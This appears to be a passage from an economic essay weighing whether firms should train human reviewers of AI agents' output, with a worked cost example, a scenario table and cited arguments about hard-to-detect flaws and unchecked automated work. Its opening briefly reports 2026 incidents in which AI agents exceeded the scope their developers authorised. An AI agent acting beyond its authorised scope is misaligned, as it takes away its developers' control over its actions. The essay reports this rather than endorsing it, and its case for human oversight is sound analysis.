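AI companies themselves still rely on people's judgment. In several incidents in 2026, agents exceeded the scope their developers had authorised. OpenAI says that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after its response to one of these incidents in July. This shows that the company wanted more human effort, but not that people are better than AI at such work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a survey in which OpenAI's researchers said they were still better than AI at judging code, data and promising ideas, though one of them doubted that this advantage would last.

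Even if AI eventually becomes the better reviewer, there may first be a long period when agents do most of the work and people still need to check it. Errors could increase during that time even as agents improve, because agents would produce more work. The combined time that agents spent working for each OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold, from about 4 hours a day to about 46. If a firm's agents produce 11 times as much work, the share that is flawed has to fall by more than 90% to keep the number of flawed outputs the same.

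Bowkis and colleagues argue that the flaws that remain may also be harder to see. Firms might release the work anyway. Catalini and colleagues describe a "runaway risk zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that skips the checking saves money, but other people may bear much of the damage.

### What if employers train too many reviewers, or too few?

For example, a firm could train 100 reviewers at a net cost of $40,000 each per year for two years, or $8 million in total. Otherwise, it would use weaker reviewers at the same pay. Each reviewer checks 500 outputs a year, of which 100 are flawed. Reviewer A from the earlier example would miss 20 of the flawed outputs, and reviewer B would miss 60. If each missed flaw costs $2,000 on average, using B instead of A costs the firm $80,000 a year per reviewer.

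The table compares training all 100 reviewers with training none, and counts losses over the ten years after the training would have ended. In the second case, AI does half of the reviewing, so the firm needs only 50 reviewers.

| What happens | Wasted if the firm trains 100 | Lost if the firm trains nobody |
|---|---|---|
| AI review surpasses experts in every field before the training ends | $8 million | Nothing |
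| AI review surpasses experts only where results can be tested | $4 million | $40 million |
| Progress stalls and people still review everything | Nothing | $80 million |

If AI soon becomes better than people at reviewing everything, most of the training will be wasted. The trainees will lose more than the firm, because they gave up years they could have spent learning something else. They may still be better than other people at explaining what a client needs, so the loss isn't complete. In this case, having too few new reviewers would do almost no harm. A shortage of existing experts could still do great harm, because somebody has to judge whether AI is ready to take over, and nobody hired at the end of 2026 would be ready to do that in 2027.

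If AI surpasses experts only where results can be tested, training too many reviewers would do little harm. Some who learned to check ordinary code might have to move to work that is harder to test, such as statistical analysis or the safety of complex systems, but they would need less training than beginners. Training too few reviewers would do much more harm, because agents would produce large amounts of work with undetected faults. METR's results so far look most like this case, with rapid gains on verifiable tasks and weaker results on tasks that require judgment, but they can't show how long the difference will last.

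If AI progress stalls, employers would be left with agents that do a lot of work but often fail. A deliberate pause would have much the same effect. A surplus of reviewers would probably lower their pay, but they could also do the agents' work themselves. A shortage would be worse than in the other cases because better AI would not arrive to end it. Firms would have to rebuild their training with fewer senior staff to teach.

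In this example, training nobody is usually the more expensive mistake, but that depends on how long a shortage lasts. If only the first two cases were possible, training all 100 people would be the better choice unless the firm thought the first case was more than about 82% likely. If the firm could hire enough good reviewers after two years instead of ten, that threshold would fall to 33%. It would be lower still if flaws cost less, and much higher for work where one missed fault could kill people.

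Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or has no fallback in case it doesn't. An employer therefore has reason to keep its present experts in practice, since only they could help that soon. It also has reason to keep training some juniors in case superintelligence takes longer, especially in fields where learning to review takes many years and the results are hard to test.
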